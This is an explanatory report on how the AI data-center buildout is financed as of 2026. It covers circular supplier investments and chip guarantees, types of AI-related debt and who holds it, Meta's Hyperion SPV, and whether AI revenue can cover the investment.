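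At $600 a share, the full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI could sell them and use the proceeds to pay for AMD's chips. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company.

The warrant works like a discount. If a lab pays $10 billion for chips and receives $2 billion of the supplier's shares almost free, it has in effect paid $8 billion. US accounting rules generally require the supplier to subtract the shares' value, as estimated on the day it granted them, from its revenue. The supplier makes no such subtraction when it buys a lab's shares at a fair price, so a cash investment like Nvidia's leaves reported sales higher than a warrant would.

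AMD's deal was firmer than Nvidia's letter of intent, since AMD and OpenAI had signed a contract and AMD had issued the warrant. But OpenAI could not claim any shares until AMD began delivering the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026. AMD's share price still rose by almost a quarter on the day the deal was announced.

### Guarantees instead of cash

A supplier can also help a customer borrow. Makers of AI chips often promise lenders that the chips will keep a certain value, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the US Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability. For example, a neocloud borrows to buy chips, and the chip maker guarantees that they will be worth at least $4 billion in three years. If they sell for only $1 billion, the chip maker pays the lender up to $3 billion.

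The Fed noted that chip designers and hyperscalers often buy shares in the same borrowers, which makes the financing circular. It warned that a downturn could hurt these suppliers much more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

Nvidia's credit guarantees had reached $118 billion by late October 2026, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). One data center project in Ohio, PORTS-Pike, accounted for $105 billion of that. Nvidia had also made $32 billion of commitments to its neocloud customers. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, described Nvidia as "double exposed" because a slump in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its stakes. Nvidia might have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time.

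Outsiders find these promises hard to add up. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven large companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, had more than $2 trillion of purchase commitments and guarantees of this kind. This total is the most they could owe, and the Fed cautions against comparing it directly with debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that this lack of transparency can make a sell-off worse because investors don't know who will bear the losses.

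### How much of the industry's business is circular?

In June 2026, the BIS tried to estimate how much of labs' spending, and of hyperscalers' and chip makers' revenue, came from circular financing. It used the multi-year commitments that companies had announced by April. It counted financing as circular when a hyperscaler takes a stake in a lab in exchange for the lab's promise to buy from it, so that the investment returns as revenue, and it counted all other financing as arm's-length.

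The BIS called circular financing "widespread". It concluded that circular deals and long leases on data centers that outside firms build together make up a "sizeable share" of the industry's financing and expected revenue.

That estimate is only as reliable as the announcements behind it. A purchase can also be called "circular" even if the supplier funded only a small part of it. Amazon's $13 billion investment in Anthropic, for example, could cover at most 12% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Anthropic has to get the other $97 billion from customers or other investors, so calling the entire $110 billion circular would exaggerate how much demand Amazon has created.

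Nvidia's accounts show that it spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. Its revenue over those nine months was about $294 billion, including $115.8 billion in the last three. If every dollar it invested had come back as a chip order, those orders would have made up about a fifth of its revenue. The true share is probably lower, because labs also spend money on staff, buildings and other suppliers. However, Nvidia's guarantees may have supported further sales, and its investments can make other investors more willing to back its customers, who can then place larger orders.

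The BIS also warned that companies disclose little about the terms of their deals, with "risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times". Suppose a neocloud borrows $800 million and pledges its chips, worth $1 billion, as collateral. A related company then borrows $500 million and pledges the same chips to another lender. Each lender believes its loan is safe. If both borrowers default and the chips sell for $600 million, that money has to cover $1.3 billion of loans. The BIS did not name a case in which this had happened.

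### Does a supplier want its customer to overspend?

An ordinary investor wants a lab to keep its costs down. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Jared James Grogan, a critic of the large labs, argues that an investor who also sells the lab computing power does not. Grogan adds that these suppliers set high prices for the labs' shares and that later investors treat those prices as a minimum.

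The argument about costs has some merit. Suppose Anthropic wastes $1 billion on computing power from Amazon, and Amazon keeps 30% of the price as profit. Amazon gains $300 million, while its share of the loss, as owner of 14.6% of Anthropic, is about $146 million. Amazon has no vote it could use to push Anthropic into such spending, but it has little to gain by objecting.

The evidence on share prices is weaker. When Amazon bought more Anthropic stock in April 2026, it paid less than half what other investors were offering. Grogan also wrote in March that the circular structure was collapsing. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public at more than four times its February valuation.

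### The case for supplier finance

Suppliers were financing their customers long before AI. Singer sold sewing machines on installment plans in the 1850s, and General Motors set up a lending company for car buyers in 1919. A supplier often understands the customer's business better than a bank does and knows what its own product would resell for, so it can reasonably take a risk that a bank would refuse. Most people would call the demand for General Motors' cars real, since the buyers wanted to drive them and most repaid their loans.

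Supplier finance can also relieve shortages. Kress said in November 2026 that Nvidia's own suppliers were "working feverishly to build more" and might need capital. If Nvidia pays for a supplier's new production line, the industry can make more chips without any lab having to order something it doesn't want. Kress also said that Nvidia examines a customer's strength and plans before helping to finance its data centers.

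The strongest defense of circular financing is that the chips it funds can support products that outside customers pay for. A law firm's demand for Claude doesn't depend on who financed the chips it runs on. If enough such customers pay, the lab can cover its bills, and the supplier's early investment will have funded a useful product sooner than customers alone could have. A lab funded with equity also has no loan to repay, so it can survive a bad year that would bankrupt a borrower.

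In November 2025, Huang defended Nvidia's investments on more commercial grounds, saying it was important that its chips run all the leading AI models (Fortune, 2025). That suggests Nvidia is partly paying to keep labs from choosing a rival's chips. Such spending can waste Nvidia shareholders' money without raising the total number of chips labs buy.

A shortage does not fully prove that demand is healthy, though, because some of the companies competing for scarce chips can afford them only with money from suppliers. If that money stopped, some of the demand would disappear.

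### Lucent's loans to telecom companies

Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent, an American maker of telephone and internet equipment. In the late 1990s, hundreds of new companies were building networks, and many had few customers and little cash. Lucent lent them money to buy its equipment. By 2000, it had promised about $8 billion in such financing, equal to roughly a quarter of its annual revenue.

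One borrower, Winstar, sold wireless internet connections to offices. Lucent had agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases. When investors stopped funding young telecom companies, Winstar could not pay its debts and filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Other customers failed or stopped ordering. Lucent had to write off loans while it was losing sales, and its revenue fell by more than half in two years.

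Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees is also about a quarter of its annual revenue, which is about $463 billion at its third-quarter pace. The comparison with Lucent is imperfect because most of Nvidia's total concerns one project and Lucent's figure included loans that customers had not yet drawn.

Nvidia is in a stronger position than Lucent was. It keeps about three quarters of its revenue after production costs, and it spent $61.2 billion buying back its own shares in the same nine months, money it could have kept if needed. Its largest customers also include some of the most profitable companies in the world. According to 樊, the Fed noted that hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until this year. The Fed also expected the pace of investment to soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom.

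People wanted the internet in 2000, and traffic kept growing after Lucent's customers failed. Those companies had built networks faster than they could find subscribers to pay for them. The same could happen to AI labs even if AI is as useful as its supporters expect.

### The outside-revenue test

The best test of a lab's demand is its revenue from customers outside the circle divided by its total costs. At 100%, the lab could pay its current bills without more money from suppliers or other investors, while at 30%, 70 cents of every dollar it spends must come from elsewhere.

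A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud is an outside customer, even though Amazon sends the bill. Amazon is inside the circle when it uses Claude in its own products, because it is also Anthropic's investor and supplier. Start-ups are harder to classify. If a software company pays a lab $100 million but collects only $40 million from its own users, venture investors are covering the other $60 million.

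In 2025, Anthropic's revenue of nearly $4.6 billion covered 36% of its costs of about $12.7 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue of $17.0 billion covered 109% of its costs, which were about $15.6 billion excluding the non-cash donation charge.

Some of that revenue came from companies in the financing circle, but Anthropic has not published how much. If a quarter of it did, outside customers would still have covered 82% of costs. Money from suppliers may well have created much of Anthropic's demand for chips in 2025, but by late 2026 its customers were paying for most of what it used.

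Anthropic's future commitments are harder to cover. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion, which is less than the $70.7 billion it must pay suppliers in the year after September 2026, even before salaries. Its outside revenue therefore has to keep growing.

OpenAI probably did much worse on this test in the third quarter of 2025, the last time outsiders could estimate its losses. It lost on the order of $10 billion that quarter, and its revenue for the whole year was about $13 billion, so customers probably covered less than a third of its costs that quarter. Its revenue may have caught up with its costs since, as Anthropic's did. Investors will be able to check when OpenAI publishes its accounts for a stock market listing.

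## Why is AI construction now funded by debt, and who holds it?

For years, the hyperscalers paid for their data centers almost entirely with cash from their own businesses, but now they also borrow heavily. The Bank of England estimated in November 2026 that they would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

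The hyperscalers still cover most of their own capital spending with cash. Even if all the money from those bonds went into construction, it would pay for only about two fifths of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. But other companies borrow to build data centers that the hyperscalers rent, and neither figure includes that debt.

### Capex outgrew cash flow

The hyperscalers' capex has been growing much faster than their operating cash flow, so even a rich company can run short within a couple of years. Suppose a company has $100 billion of operating cash flow and spends $60 billion on capex. At the growth rates Epoch AI calculated, a year later it has $123 billion and spends $102 billion. The year after that, it has $151 billion and spends $173 billion, so it needs $22 billion from somewhere else, even though its operating cash flow has grown by half.

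Amazon's free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. By October 2026, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, according to Stanciuc's article on the $3 trillion in commitments.

These companies could sell new shares instead of borrowing, but Aldasoro and colleagues think that would be slow and expensive, because AI share prices swing widely and new shares dilute existing owners. Debt also suits managers who expect AI to pay off. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year, is worth $2.5 trillion and needs $25 billion. If it sells shares, the buyers get about 1% of its profits, or $1 billion a year. If it borrows at 5%, it pays $1.25 billion a year in interest, or about $1 billion after tax, so the two options cost about the same at today's profits. If profits double, the new shareholders get $2 billion a year, but the lenders get $1.25 billion whether profits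 double or halve.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) projected that AI infrastructure might cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and that outside investors would provide about half, mostly as debt. That averages roughly $500 billion a year. Companies borrowed more than that in the first ten months of 2026, by the US Federal Reserve's broader count of computing debt.

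### How much have they borrowed?

Published totals range from $305 billion to $4 trillion because they measure different things. The Fed figures below come from Lichtenberg's description of the Fed's November 2026 financial stability report.

| Amount | Counted by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over $305bn | Bank of England | Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds in 2026, with a forecast for the last weeks |
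| Over $680bn | Federal Reserve | Debt that companies of all kinds issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October |
| Over $800bn | Fed governor Michael Barr | All debt on the balance sheets of seven large companies by the end of 2026 (forecast) |
| Over $1.1tn | Federal Reserve | Public debt for advanced computing still outstanding in October 2026 |
| Just over $4tn | Bank of England | Hyperscalers' debt plus several kinds of promised payments |

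The $680 billion is about five times what companies issued for the same purpose in all of 2023. It equals roughly 60% of the $1.1 trillion outstanding, so much of this debt is less than a year old and has never been through a downturn.

Even the Fed's total is incomplete. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), it includes public sales and bonds that companies sell only to large institutions, but leaves out loans and notes that a borrower places directly with a few lenders. The $599 billion in that headline is an estimate separate from the Fed's total.

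The Bank of England's $305 billion is about 8% of this year's investment-grade corporate bonds, which are bonds from companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The Fed puts advanced computing at about 31% of investment-grade issuance, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed's share is much higher partly because it counts chip makers and other borrowers besides hyperscalers, and because it excludes banks and other financial companies from the total. Only the Fed's figure measures AI's share of the bond market for non-financial companies.

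### What the $4 trillion counts

The Bank of England's largest figure, just over $4 trillion, adds leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities to existing debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). A backup facility is a promise to provide money if another source fails. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the Bank counts SpaceX as a hyperscaler alongside the usual five.

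The companies get something in return for most of these payments, so the figure is not a forecast of losses. If Microsoft rents a data center for $1 billion a year and earns only $600 million from it, it loses $400 million. It loses nothing if the data center earns more than the rent.

Some of the promises also cannot come due together. A company that rents a building and guarantees its value owes rent if it stays and may owe a guarantee payment if it leaves. Adding the full rent to the full guarantee therefore overstates the most it could have to pay.

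The Fed warns that its own similar total, more than $3 trillion in promised payments, counts a dollar due in decades the same as a dollar due now. A 30-year lease at $1 billion a year counts as $30 billion, but a company earning 5% interest could cover it by setting aside about $15 billion today.

The $4 trillion still matters because the companies must make many of these payments whether or not AI succeeds. The Bank of England warned that the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. It also said off-balance-sheet arrangements make it harder to judge whether a company can afford what it might owe.

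### Six ways to borrow

Types of AI debt differ a great deal in who borrows, what collateral backs the debt, and in what order investors take losses. Collateral is property that a lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay.

| Type of debt | Borrower | Collateral | Typical lenders | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | Hyperscaler | Usually none | Insurers, pension funds, bond funds | Its shareholders |
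| High-yield bonds | Neocloud or data center developer | Sometimes a building and its lease | High-yield bond funds | Its shareholders |
| Private credit | Developer or smaller technology company | Present in about half of loans | Private credit funds, insurers | The company's owners |
| Securitized debt | Entity that owns finished data centers | Buildings and rent | Insurers, bond funds | The entity's owner, then buyers of the riskiest slice |
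| Chip-backed loans | Neocloud or its subsidiary | Chips and customer contracts | Private credit funds, banks | The neocloud, or a supplier that guaranteed the chips' value |
| SPV debt | Separate entity that rents to a hyperscaler | Data center and lease | Bond funds, insurers | The entity's owners and any guarantor |

**Corporate bonds.** According to 樊, investment-grade technology companies issued most of the $680 billion that the Fed counted. A hyperscaler owes this money whatever happens to its data centers. If Alphabet closed one, it would still owe its bondholders and could pay them from search advertising. Investors trust that business enough to lend for very long periods. In February 2026, Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in British pounds.

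**High-yield bonds.** Companies with weaker finances pay higher interest. CoreWeave sold $2 billion of five-year bonds at 9.25% in May 2025. A guarantee from another company can make such bonds easier to sell. TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin miner, raised $3.2 billion at 7.75% in October 2025 to build data centers in New York State. The tenant is Fluidstack, a young cloud company, and Google agreed to cover part of Fluidstack's obligations if it failed to pay. Google therefore supports the project without owning it or adding to its own reported debt.

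**Private credit** consists of loans that investment funds and other non-banks make directly and usually keep until repayment. Aldasoro and colleagues found that funds' outstanding loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and from less than 1% of all such lending to almost 8%. They expected the total to reach $300–600 billion by 2030. Their data come from PitchBook categories that include "Big Data" and "Cloud Tech", so the $200 billion includes loans to software companies as well as data centers.

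The AI loans averaged $169 million, compared with $90 million for other loans, but lenders charged nearly the same credit spread (the extra interest above a safe benchmark) on both, at 6.2 percentage points for AI loans and 6.1 for the others. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that these similar spreads fit badly with AI companies' high share prices, and that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders expect too much.

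Lenders and shareholders could also both be right. Lenders get no extra payment if a company becomes ten times as valuable, so they can charge an ordinary spread for ordinary default risk while shareholders pay for the chance of a huge success. The more worrying possibility is that lenders treat AI borrowers as ordinary because few have had time to fail.

**Securitized debt.** A developer with finished, rented data centers can pool them in a separate entity, which sells debt backed by the rent. Suppose the data centers are worth $1 billion. The entity sells $600 million of safe debt and $250 million of riskier debt, and the developer keeps the remaining $150 million as equity. If the buildings then sell for only $700 million, the developer loses everything and holders of the riskier debt lose $150 million. Holders of the safe debt are repaid in full, which is why they accept a lower interest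 rate.

**Chip-backed loans.** CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone, with Nvidia chips as collateral. Crusoe, Fluidstack and Lambda have borrowed the same way, according to *data centers the canary in the ai hype coalmine*, from the newsletter materialtech. Lenders usually want a claim on the customer's payments too, because used chips may be hard to sell in a slump, when other neoclouds would be selling theirs. If the chip supplier guarantees the debt, it takes on that risk. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt behind the Google chips that Anthropic leases.

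### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta is building Hyperion, a very large data center campus, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would finance the project with Blue Owl, an American investment firm, through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that owns an asset and borrows against it.

1. Meta put the land and unfinished buildings into a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl took 80% of it and contributed about $7 billion in cash. Meta kept 20% and received a one-time payment of about $3 billion.
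2. An SPV on Blue Owl's side, called Beignet Investor, sold about $27 billion of bonds that mature in 2049. The bond manager PIMCO bought roughly $18 billion of them.
3. The venture spends the money on buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Its budget of about $27 billion does not include the AI chips.
4. Meta rents the whole campus once it opens. The first lease lasts only four years, and Meta can then extend it or leave. The rent covers the payments on the bonds.
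5. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value, Meta pays the venture compensation under a residual value guarantee.

The guarantee matters most to the bondholders. Without it, they would have lent until 2049 against a promise of four years' rent.

Suppose Meta leaves after the first lease, around 2033, when the SPV still owes $24 billion. The guarantee sets a minimum value of $24 billion, but the campus sells for only $14 billion. Meta pays the missing $10 billion, the SPV repays its bondholders in full, and nothing remains for the venture's owners. Blue Owl's investors therefore lose their equity, and Meta loses its 20% share as well as the $10 billion. The bondholders lose money only if Meta can't pay or the terms of the guarantee don't cover what happened. (The amounts in this example are invented.)

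If the campus is instead worth $30 billion in 2033, Meta can leave without paying anything, and the owners keep the $6 billion that remains after the debt.

The rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating. The SPV still had to pay about 2.25 percentage points above the yield on US government bonds, while Meta paid about 1.1 points above it on the longest bonds it sold in its own name that month. On $27 billion, the difference is about $310 million a year, which Meta pays through its rent.

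In exchange, Meta gets the right to leave and keeps the SPV's debt off its balance sheet. Accounting rules let Meta wait until the lease begins to record it, and record a liability for the guarantee only if a payment becomes probable. Anyone looking only at Meta's reported debt would miss a $27 billion project. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that structures of this kind hide leverage but don't remove it.

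The exit clause is valuable, but probably less so than it seems. Meta is most likely to want to leave if demand for AI has collapsed. Other companies would then be leaving their data centers too, so the campus would sell for little and the guarantee would cost Meta the most.

### Long debt and short-lived assets

A company has a maturity mismatch when it borrows for longer than the asset it buys will be useful. Data centers are prone to this because the building can last for decades, but newer chips may make the old ones uneconomic within several years.

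Suppose a cloud company borrows $7.5 billion for chips and repays it in equal installments over 15 years. After six years it has repaid $3 billion and still owes $4.5 billion. If the chips are no longer worth running and the company has no spare cash, it has to borrow another $7.5 billion to replace them. It would then owe $12 billion and have one working set of chips. The company can afford this if its revenue has grown enough, but if revenue is flat, it has 60% more debt than it started with and the same income.

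Most lenders to weaker companies know this and ask for their money back sooner. In the study by Aldasoro and colleagues, private loans to AI companies lasted 4.7 years on average, about the same as other private loans. A short loan creates the opposite problem when it funds a building. A developer that borrows for five years against a data center that needs 20 years of rent to pay for itself must find a new lender in year five. If interest rates have risen or lenders have become less willing to fund AI, the developer may fail even though its tenant has paid every month.

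Hyperion mostly avoids the problem with chips, since Meta buys those separately. Its weak point is that the lease lasts four years and the bonds about 24. The guarantee covers most of that gap, but if the campus opens in 2029, the guarantee ends in about 2045, four years before the last bonds mature. The SPV should have repaid much of the debt by 2045.

Very long bonds are less dangerous for a hyperscaler. Alphabet's 100-year bond will outlast any chip it pays for, but the lenders are relying on Alphabet's whole business for repayment. Their risk is instead that the business may not exist in 2126.

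### Who holds the debt?

No one has a full list of holders. The Fed found that developers borrow against hyperscalers' leases, and that holders of the riskier slices of this debt include high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies, which are funds that lend to smaller firms and often sell shares to the public. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter rules on data centers, also lists pension funds, mutual funds, real estate trusts and individual investors in *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, but doesn't say how much each group holds.

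The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the sector, according to the Fed. That figure covers large technology companies and electric utilities as well as developers, SPVs and private credit funds. A loan to a new developer with one tenant is far more likely to default than a loan to Microsoft, but both count toward the total.

Banks often lend to developers indirectly, through funds that repay the bank before their own investors. Suppose a private credit fund raises $600 million from pension funds, borrows $400 million from a bank and lends the full $1 billion to a developer. If the developer fails and the fund recovers only $700 million, the bank gets its $400 million back and the pension funds get $300 million of their $600 million. The bank would lose money only if the fund recovered less than 40% of its loan to the developer.

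Pension funds in this position usually cannot withdraw quickly. Aldasoro and colleagues note that most private credit funds lock in investors' money for the life of their loans, around four to eight years. That makes a sudden run less likely than at a bank, but investors also have to wait years to learn how much they have lost.

According to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), euro-area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but they have strong links to non-banks that could pass losses on to them. The ECB considers some of those non-banks more vulnerable than the banks.

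Euro-area investors also hold AI debt directly, because American technology companies now sell bonds in euros to help pay for infrastructure, as Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports. The buyers include investors who never chose to invest in AI. A German insurer that promises customers pensions in euros prefers bonds in euros, and a fund that tracks a euro bond index must buy whatever the largest issuers sell. The ECB warned that losses could therefore spread from shares to credit markets and funds if investors' view of AI changed, according to Colliander's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (2026).

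Owning several kinds of AI debt may also spread risk less than investors expect. A pension fund could hold Meta's shares, Meta's bonds and Beignet's bonds, and have money in an insurer that bought all three. All four investments would depend on Meta.

### How strong are the borrowers?

Companies that can afford the debt owe most of it. At the end of 2025, S&P rated Microsoft AAA, its highest rating, Alphabet AA+, Amazon AA and Meta AA-. The large AI companies have historically had much less debt relative to their assets than other American firms, so they entered 2026 with room to borrow. Barr expects seven companies to have $800 billion of debt by the end of 2026, which is only slightly more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest this year.

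John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in the summer that he was "not as worried about the financial stability from the leverage right now" because companies with high earnings were doing the borrowing, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, said the data center boom was less than half the size of the American housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP. Apollo is one of the largest private lenders, so it has an interest in the boom continuing.

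Williams's argument works best for the four richest companies. Oracle, which is building largely for OpenAI, had a BBB rating at the end of 2025, two steps above high-yield. CoreWeave and TeraWulf have weaker credit still. Microsoft's high earnings help CoreWeave's lenders only if Microsoft is renting CoreWeave's machines and keeps doing so. Williams also spoke in August, before the Fed published its count of leases and guarantees.

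### Does AI borrowing crowd out other borrowers?

Heavy borrowing by hyperscalers can also hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI, an effect economists call crowding out. If lenders have a limited amount to lend and hyperscalers want much more of it, a supermarket chain may have to pay a higher interest rate on a loan to build a warehouse.

AI investment "may be contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates" (rates after subtracting inflation), according to the Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. The amounts borrowed are large enough to make this plausible. The Bank calculated that hyperscalers, chip makers and data center operators together were borrowing more in the bond market than the governments of some large advanced economies, including the UK. It expects their borrowing needs to grow in 2027.

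So far, there is little sign in the corporate bond market that AI companies' borrowing is reducing demand for other companies' bonds. If it were, those companies would probably have had to offer wider spreads. According to 樊's summary of the Fed's November report, credit spreads on corporate bonds were still below their long-run median. Investment-grade spreads had hardly changed since the spring, and high-yield spreads had risen slightly.

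Spreads would not show a broader kind of crowding out, though, in which AI borrowing raises the government's rate along with companies' rates. Suppose the government pays 4% and the supermarket chain pays 5%. If AI borrowing pushes both rates up by 0.3 percentage points, the spread is still one percentage point, but a $1 billion loan costs the chain another $3 million a year.

Government bond yields rose in 2026, to near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. The Bank of England attributed the UK rise mainly to energy prices and resilient growth, which led investors to expect higher central bank rates. For countries such as France, it put more weight on fiscal and political uncertainty. AI investment helped sustain growth, so it may also have raised borrowing costs, but nobody has separated its effect from the others.

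## Can AI revenue repay the investment?

Investors and lenders will get their money back only if customers pay enough for AI to cover the cost of building and running it. Customers probably don't pay that much yet. Several independent estimates suggest that yearly AI revenue would have to grow five- or sixfold by 2030 to justify the planned construction. Anthropic's sales have grown much faster than that, but they are only a small part of the total.

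### The payback condition

A data center pays for itself if its yearly revenue is at least:

*cost of the assets ÷ useful life in years + yearly operating costs + yearly return owed to investors*

Each year, revenue has to cover part of the purchase price and operating costs such as electricity, staff and repairs. It also has to provide the return that lenders and shareholders could have earned elsewhere at similar risk.

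A hypothetical company has $700 billion of assets, roughly what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. It spends $100 billion a year on operations and owes its investors a 10% annual return, or $70 billion. If the assets last five years, it must also recover $140 billion of their cost each year, so it needs $310 billion of annual revenue. If they last only three years, the yearly cost to recover rises to about $233 billion and the revenue needed to about $403 billion.

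This rule is rough and somewhat too strict. The owner recovers part of its capital every year, so the return it owes should shrink each year. If it repaid the $700 billion in equal yearly installments, like a mortgage, the two thresholds would be about $285 billion and $381 billion.

Buildings also last longer than chips. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If the other third lasts 20 years, the original thresholds fall to about $275 billion with five-year chips and $337 billion with three-year chips.

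### How much AI revenue is there now?

Nobody publishes a reliable total for AI revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace of $68 billion a year is public, but OpenAI's latest known figure is about $13 billion for 2025. AI revenue at the big cloud companies is even harder to measure. Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry, complains in *The AI Demand Bubble* (Where's Your Ed At) that Amazon, Google and Microsoft reported record cloud growth without saying how much of it came from AI.

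Adding labs' revenue to cloud providers' revenue would count many dollars twice. Anthropic's customers paid it $17.0 billion in the third quarter, and it spent about $9.9 billion on computing, which its suppliers recorded as their own revenue. Adding the two figures gives $26.9 billion, about $9.9 billion more than customers paid. A sound total would add what customers pay the labs to the AI revenue that cloud providers earn from everyone else. The correction could be large. Zitron estimates in *The AI Industry Is Losing* (Where's Your Ed At) that OpenAI and Anthropic provide at least 20% of the three companies' cloud revenue.

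"Run-rate" revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026) points out that if a large customer leaves the next month, the run rate still includes a full year of that customer's spending. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion in the second quarter, but its actual revenue for the whole first half was about $16 billion. In this case the run rate was a fair forecast, since third-quarter sales were slightly above the pace it implied.

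Bernstein and Cummings (2026) write in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that the hyperscalers need $2.4–3.0 trillion of additional yearly AI revenue by 2030, about five to six times what they make now. The best available total for what they make now is the one this implies, roughly $500 billion a year, under what the two economists call "the most general possible assumptions".

I would treat that as a ceiling.

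In *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, Peck (2026) reports that the same economists found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between the hyperscalers' spending and their AI revenue since 2024. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) put the five hyperscalers' capex for 2024 to 2026 at about $1.36 trillion, including a forecast for 2026. A gap of nearly $1 trillion would leave only around $400 billion of AI revenue over the three years.

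Before the boom, those five companies were already investing about $155 billion a year, so the boom has added about $900 billion over three years. Scaling the example to that size gives a revenue threshold of about $400 billion a year with a five-year life and almost $520 billion with a three-year life. Revenue of $500 billion a year would exceed the first threshold but fall just short of the second, and revenue much below $400 billion would miss both. Goldman Sachs concluded in September that the hyperscalers' AI revenue was still too low to break even on their capex, according to Peck, although the bank was more hopeful about eventual returns.

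### How much revenue do the builders need by 2030?

The threshold rises with every year of construction. If companies invest $700 billion a year in assets that last five years, they will eventually have five years' worth of assets in use and need five times $310 billion, or $1.55 trillion, every year.

Spending is still growing, so most estimates are higher. The range of $2.4–3.0 trillion comes from Callum Williams of the Economist, who compared several analysts' estimates. Bernstein and Cummings were struck by how close the estimates were. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but they all depend on similar guesses about discount rates and depreciation.

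The consulting firm Bain estimates that repaying data center investments would take $6 trillion a year in AI revenue, as reported in *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026). Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031 and assumes that this spending should be about 25% of revenue. At 50%, the required revenue would be $3 trillion. The payback rule gives about $3.3 trillion for the same spending, so Bain's total is high mainly because of the ratio it chose.

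More worryingly, Bain estimates that today's consumer and business markets for AI could be worth up to $1.8 trillion by 2031, well short of $2.4 trillion. The builders would have to earn the rest in markets that are still small, such as robotics, autonomous vehicles and AI-designed drugs.

| Yearly revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $13bn |
| Anthropic, at its third-quarter 2026 pace | $68bn |
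| Needed for $700bn of assets, five-year life | $310bn |
| Needed for $700bn of assets, three-year life | $403bn |
| Hyperscalers' current AI revenue, on the broadest assumptions | About $500bn |
| Needed if companies invest $700bn every year | $1.55tn |
| Needed by 2030 (Bernstein and Cummings) | $2.4–3.0tn |
| Needed by 2031 (Bain) | $6tn |

### How long will the chips last?

A company's current profits look better if it assumes that its servers will last longer than they do. The small cloud company in the earlier example spread the $42 million cost of its servers over six years, or $7 million a year. If the servers are worthless after three years, the true cost was $14 million a year, and the company has to write off the remaining $21 million at once. *AI Capex Arms Race*, an essay on the spending boom, notes that the size of any shortfall from overestimating how long servers last is disputed.

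Accounting doesn't change whether the investment pays off, because the company has already spent the cash. The return depends on how long the chips earn more than they cost to run. An owner may also retire working chips early to make room for better ones. If a data center can't get more electricity and new chips do three times as much work per watt, keeping the old chips wastes scarce power. If new chips are scarce instead, the owner will keep the old ones running.

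The Bank of England's July 2026 report calls the evidence on chip lifetimes mixed. Shortages and demand for older chips suggest long lives, but rapid innovation could shorten them. Buildings can also become outdated early if they can't support the latest chips. Wachter and Wachter assume that servers and chips last four years, while Alphabet generally uses six years in its accounts.

Current demand for old chips is weak evidence about future demand for today's new chips once they age. Companies bought far fewer chips in 2021 than in 2026, so a five-year-old chip will face much more competition from others of its age in 2031 than it does today.

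### Idle chips and missing electricity

Most of a data center's costs stay the same when its chips are idle. Suppose the $700 billion of assets could earn $400 billion a year if customers used them all the time. To reach $310 billion, the owner has to keep them busy 78% of the time. At 60%, the owner earns $240 billion, which covers depreciation and operating costs but leaves nothing for investors.

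Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that in late 2026 companies renting out chips had customers lined up for years, even as analysts trimmed their forecasts of AI spending. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds that tight supplies of AI chips and memory have led companies further up the supply chain to invest more. Once their new factories open, the shortage should ease and rental prices will probably fall.

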